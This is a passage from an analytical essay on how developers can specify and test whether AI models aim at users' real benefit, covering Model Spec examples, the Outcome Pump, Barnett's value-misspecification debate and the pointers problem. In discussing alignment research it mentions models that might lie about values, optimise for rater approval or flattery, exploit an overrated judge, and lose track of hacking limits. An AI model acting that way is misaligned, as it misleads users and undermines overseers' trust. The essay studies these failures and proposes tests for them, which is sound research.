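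Developers can explain a concept further with examples, but only some examples help. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions of the Model Spec similar in substance, but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The scheduler example had the same problem. An example in which an assistant should refuse to help a user hide a serious illness from a doctor fits "do what benefits the user", "do what a cautious company would prefer" and "do what most people would approve of". To separate these readings, a developer needs cases in which they give different answers, such as a user who wants a frank opinion that most people would find too harsh.

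A model may also fail to follow a well-written document. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. When a model departs from the document, it may have misunderstood a word, or training may have taught it to pursue something else.

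### Understanding a goal and caring about it

Long before language models could discuss ethics, AI researchers argued about how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome its owner can describe to it more likely. The owner wants to save their mother from a burning building, but the device doesn't understand English, so the owner tells it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, which kills her and throws her body away from the centre, as instructed.

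The owner could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each prohibition still allows other disasters, because the owner cares about her health, her state of mind, the neighbours and much else that a short wish omits. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Telling an assistant only to minimise the price of dinner creates a milder version of this problem.

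In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay concerns how much information human values contain, and therefore how much a developer must build into a system's goals, not what a very intelligent system could predict or understand. He rejects the interpretation of some readers, who took the essay to predict that machines would never grasp what people value and considered it refuted once language models plainly understood that nobody wants their mother blown out of a building.

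A machine could work out exactly what its developers intended and have no inclination to do it. Nick Bostrom discussed this distinction between understanding a goal and pursuing it in *Superintelligence* (2014), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited in a research agenda. The institute compared such a machine to people, who don't give up contraception when they learn that sex evolved for reproduction.

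The success of GPT-4 reopened the argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) agrees that MIRI never expected machines to remain ignorant of human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument concerns a step between understanding values and caring about them, producing an explicit function that reports how good an outcome is. A machine that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett argues that this brings developers close to a function about as reliable as an ordinary person. Because MIRI had expected this step to be hard, he concludes that it should now think alignment is somewhat easier than it had thought.

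In a reply below the essay, Yudkowsky objected that getting something into a machine's preferences is different from getting it into the machine's predictions. Another critic pointed out that a developer could always have had the machine phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thought this solved much. A defender of Barnett answered that a stranger would be slow and lack the context of the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could use everything the system knows.

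Part of the disagreement concerns how much a developer still has to specify once a model has the right concept. Suppose that describing benefit from scratch takes ten million bits of information, but a trained model already has a million concepts, and benefit is one of them. Picking one item out of a million takes only about

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits.

This supports Barnett, because the assistant has learned most of what is needed to describe the goal before anyone specifies it. But "what the user will approve of" is probably also among the million concepts, and picking it out takes about 20 bits too. If raters sometimes reward a pleasing reply over a helpful one, training may well lead the assistant to aim for approval. A good set of concepts therefore makes the right target easy to describe but doesn't ensure that training finds it.

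A judge that is as good as an ordinary person may also fail when a system searches hard for high scores. Suppose that a judge badly overrates one plan in 1,000, giving it a higher score than any good plan. An assistant that considers n plans and picks the one with the highest score gets a bad plan with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For ten plans this is about 1%, but for 10,000 plans it is more than 99.99%. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thinks current models do care about our preferences, and that the difficulty is to make powerful systems care robustly enough for the caring to survive much stronger optimisation. A fairly good judge of benefit is safe for a booking assistant that compares ten restaurants, but not for an assistant that searches through thousands of ways to rearrange a user's finances.

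One commenter also asked the critics how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences without having any of its own, and what observation would distinguish the two. This question has become easier to study in assistants since 2023, because researchers can compare what a model judges best with what it does, and can change its hidden states to see whether its choices change too. An assistant that regularly acts on its judgement of what is beneficial, even when doing otherwise would earn it more reward, gives users most of what they need from caring, whether or not it counts as caring.

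### What a person's values are about

Even a system that cares about the right thing needs some way of identifying that thing in the world. A parent who books a dinner wants her coeliac daughter to stay well. She doesn't merely want to believe that her daughter is well. But her ratings can depend only on what she knows. In symbols, training on her ratings favours

E[U | what she sees],

her estimate of how well things went, whereas she wants a high value of U itself. If the daughter falls ill at a friend's house two days later and nobody connects this with the restaurant, the booking still gets five stars.

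Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats this as one symptom of a deeper problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that people mind genocide only when it is reported in the news.

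Wentworth objects to having the system simply aim at what really happens, because people's values refer to things in their own picture of the world, such as friends, illnesses and cars, and some of these things may not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for an assistant to make happy. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in the system's own picture of it corresponds to the things a person's values refer to.

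*The pointers problem distilled* gives the example of depression, a concept that helps people explain someone's mood and decide how to help them. A machine might model the world accurately without this concept. A language model is less likely to lack it, because it was trained on a vast amount of writing by and about people with depression. Wentworth thinks that even a very different mind would recognise some of our concepts, such as "tree", because they pick out patterns that help to predict things. The same is probably true of illness and debt. Whether a week off was "a proper rest" depends much more on the user's own ideas, which an assistant has to learn from her.

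Some wishes rest on beliefs that the assistant has no reason to share. If a user won't sit at a table for thirteen because she thinks it unlucky, the assistant can easily book for twelve or fourteen. This won't change her luck, but she will enjoy the evening more, and the choice is hers. A false belief is a more serious problem when it affects something the user cares about for other reasons. A user who wants a "detox" menu because she thinks it will cure her liver disease cares more about her liver than about the menu. If the assistant takes her request at face value, it acts on a concept that refers to nothing, so it should tell her that the menu won't help and suggest that she ask her doctor.

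Joint inference of the kind Rane and colleagues propose would help with part of this, because it tries to recover how the person pictures the situation. But their experiment didn't cover the case where the pointers problem is hardest, which is when the system and the person have different maps. Both used the same map, and the only possible difference was that the person might not have noticed the notches.

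### Having the concept, aiming at it and keeping to it

Separating three requirements clarifies much of the debate. An assistant must have the concept of benefit, training must make that concept the assistant's target, and the assistant must keep to that target in situations that training didn't cover. Barnett's evidence mainly concerns the first requirement, while his critics worry about the other two.

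Recent evidence that models have the concept is fairly encouraging. Small models encode whether something good or bad happened to a person, and at least one has a usable representation of the particular user. But nobody has yet shown that an assistant combines these to represent what would leave a particular user better off than she would otherwise have been, and distinguishes this from what she would praise.

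The GPT-4o update shows how easily a reward can favour something other than the intended concept. Evidence also suggests that developers can influence what training targets. When two developers fine-tuned the same Llama weights, Reblitz-Richardson found a gap between judging and acting in only one of the resulting models. Askell and colleagues report that even quite narrow training often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself. If so, a few well-chosen examples of real care could have broad effects, and so could a few examples of flattery.

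The evidence is least encouraging on whether models keep to the target. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, reminders of the exercise's limits lost much of their effect within three steps. Those limits concerned hacking rather than anyone's benefit, and newer models have done better. Still, a model that loses track of an explicit limit so quickly may also lose track of something as vague as a user's flourishing during a day-long task.

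Because any of these tasks may fail, developers also want to be able to correct a system afterwards. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight even over its broader ethics, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken views without knowing it. Yudkowsky doubts that a system can get such concepts from text. He argued in the discussion of Barnett's essay that it would need goals such as corrigibility (accepting correction), which people don't have in everyday life. Another commenter replied that people do write about such goals. An assistant doesn't need a subtle notion of corrigibility to stop when its user says "stop", and a developer can test directly whether it does.

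A developer could test all three tasks with the same set of cases. In each case, what benefits the user would differ from what she would approve of, what most customers like and what earns the assistant a good score. The developer would first ask which option benefits the user, then let the assistant choose for her, and finally place the same choice near the end of a long job in an unfamiliar setting. An assistant that answers the direct question wrongly probably lacks the concept or misunderstands the word. If it answers correctly but chooses wrongly in the short version, training has probably given it another target. If it chooses wrongly only in the long job, it has the right target but doesn't keep to it.

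### Who chooses what counts as benefit

These tests need an answer key, but people disagree about what benefits someone. A hedonist and a desire theorist, for example, would mark some cases differently. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues note that people often disagree violently about values, and that societies use elections and courts to settle the practical consequences. They argue that the process for AI should also be democratic and open to everyone. Voting is a reasonable way to decide how an assistant may treat other people, but a poor way to decide whether a particular user should spend her week off on a beach.

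OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. It also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. But this requires some view of what benefits users, so OpenAI can't entirely avoid judging what is good. If a user asks only for "a nice week off", the assistant has to fall back on a default influenced by whoever trained it.

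Training on averaged ratings also involves a choice, though a less explicit one. Suppose 60% of users are better off with blunt comments on their work and 40% with gentle ones. Training with a reward model that follows the majority makes the assistant blunt with everyone, which is wrong for the other 40%. If the assistant asks each user, or learns from her past responses, it can suit nearly all of them, and nobody needs to decide which kind of comment is better for people in general.

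When a choice mainly affects the user, it seems best for the assistant to follow her conception of a good life, or published defaults if she hasn't expressed one. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. When a choice affects others, as when a user wants help pressing her elderly father to sell his house, her conception can't settle the matter alone, because her father's interests count too. Laws and public rules should also limit what the assistant may do for her.

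A user's own conception can also conflict with itself. Someone trying to drink less may ask for restaurants without a bar on Monday, then for the nearest cocktails on Friday night. Anthropic's standard of what she would endorse on reflection favours the Monday request, but an assistant that always decides which of her wishes is the reflective one takes control of a large part of her life. The assistant could instead ask her on Monday what it should do if she changes her mind. If she wants a reminder, it can remind her on Friday that she is trying to drink less, then tell her where the bar is if she still wants to go.
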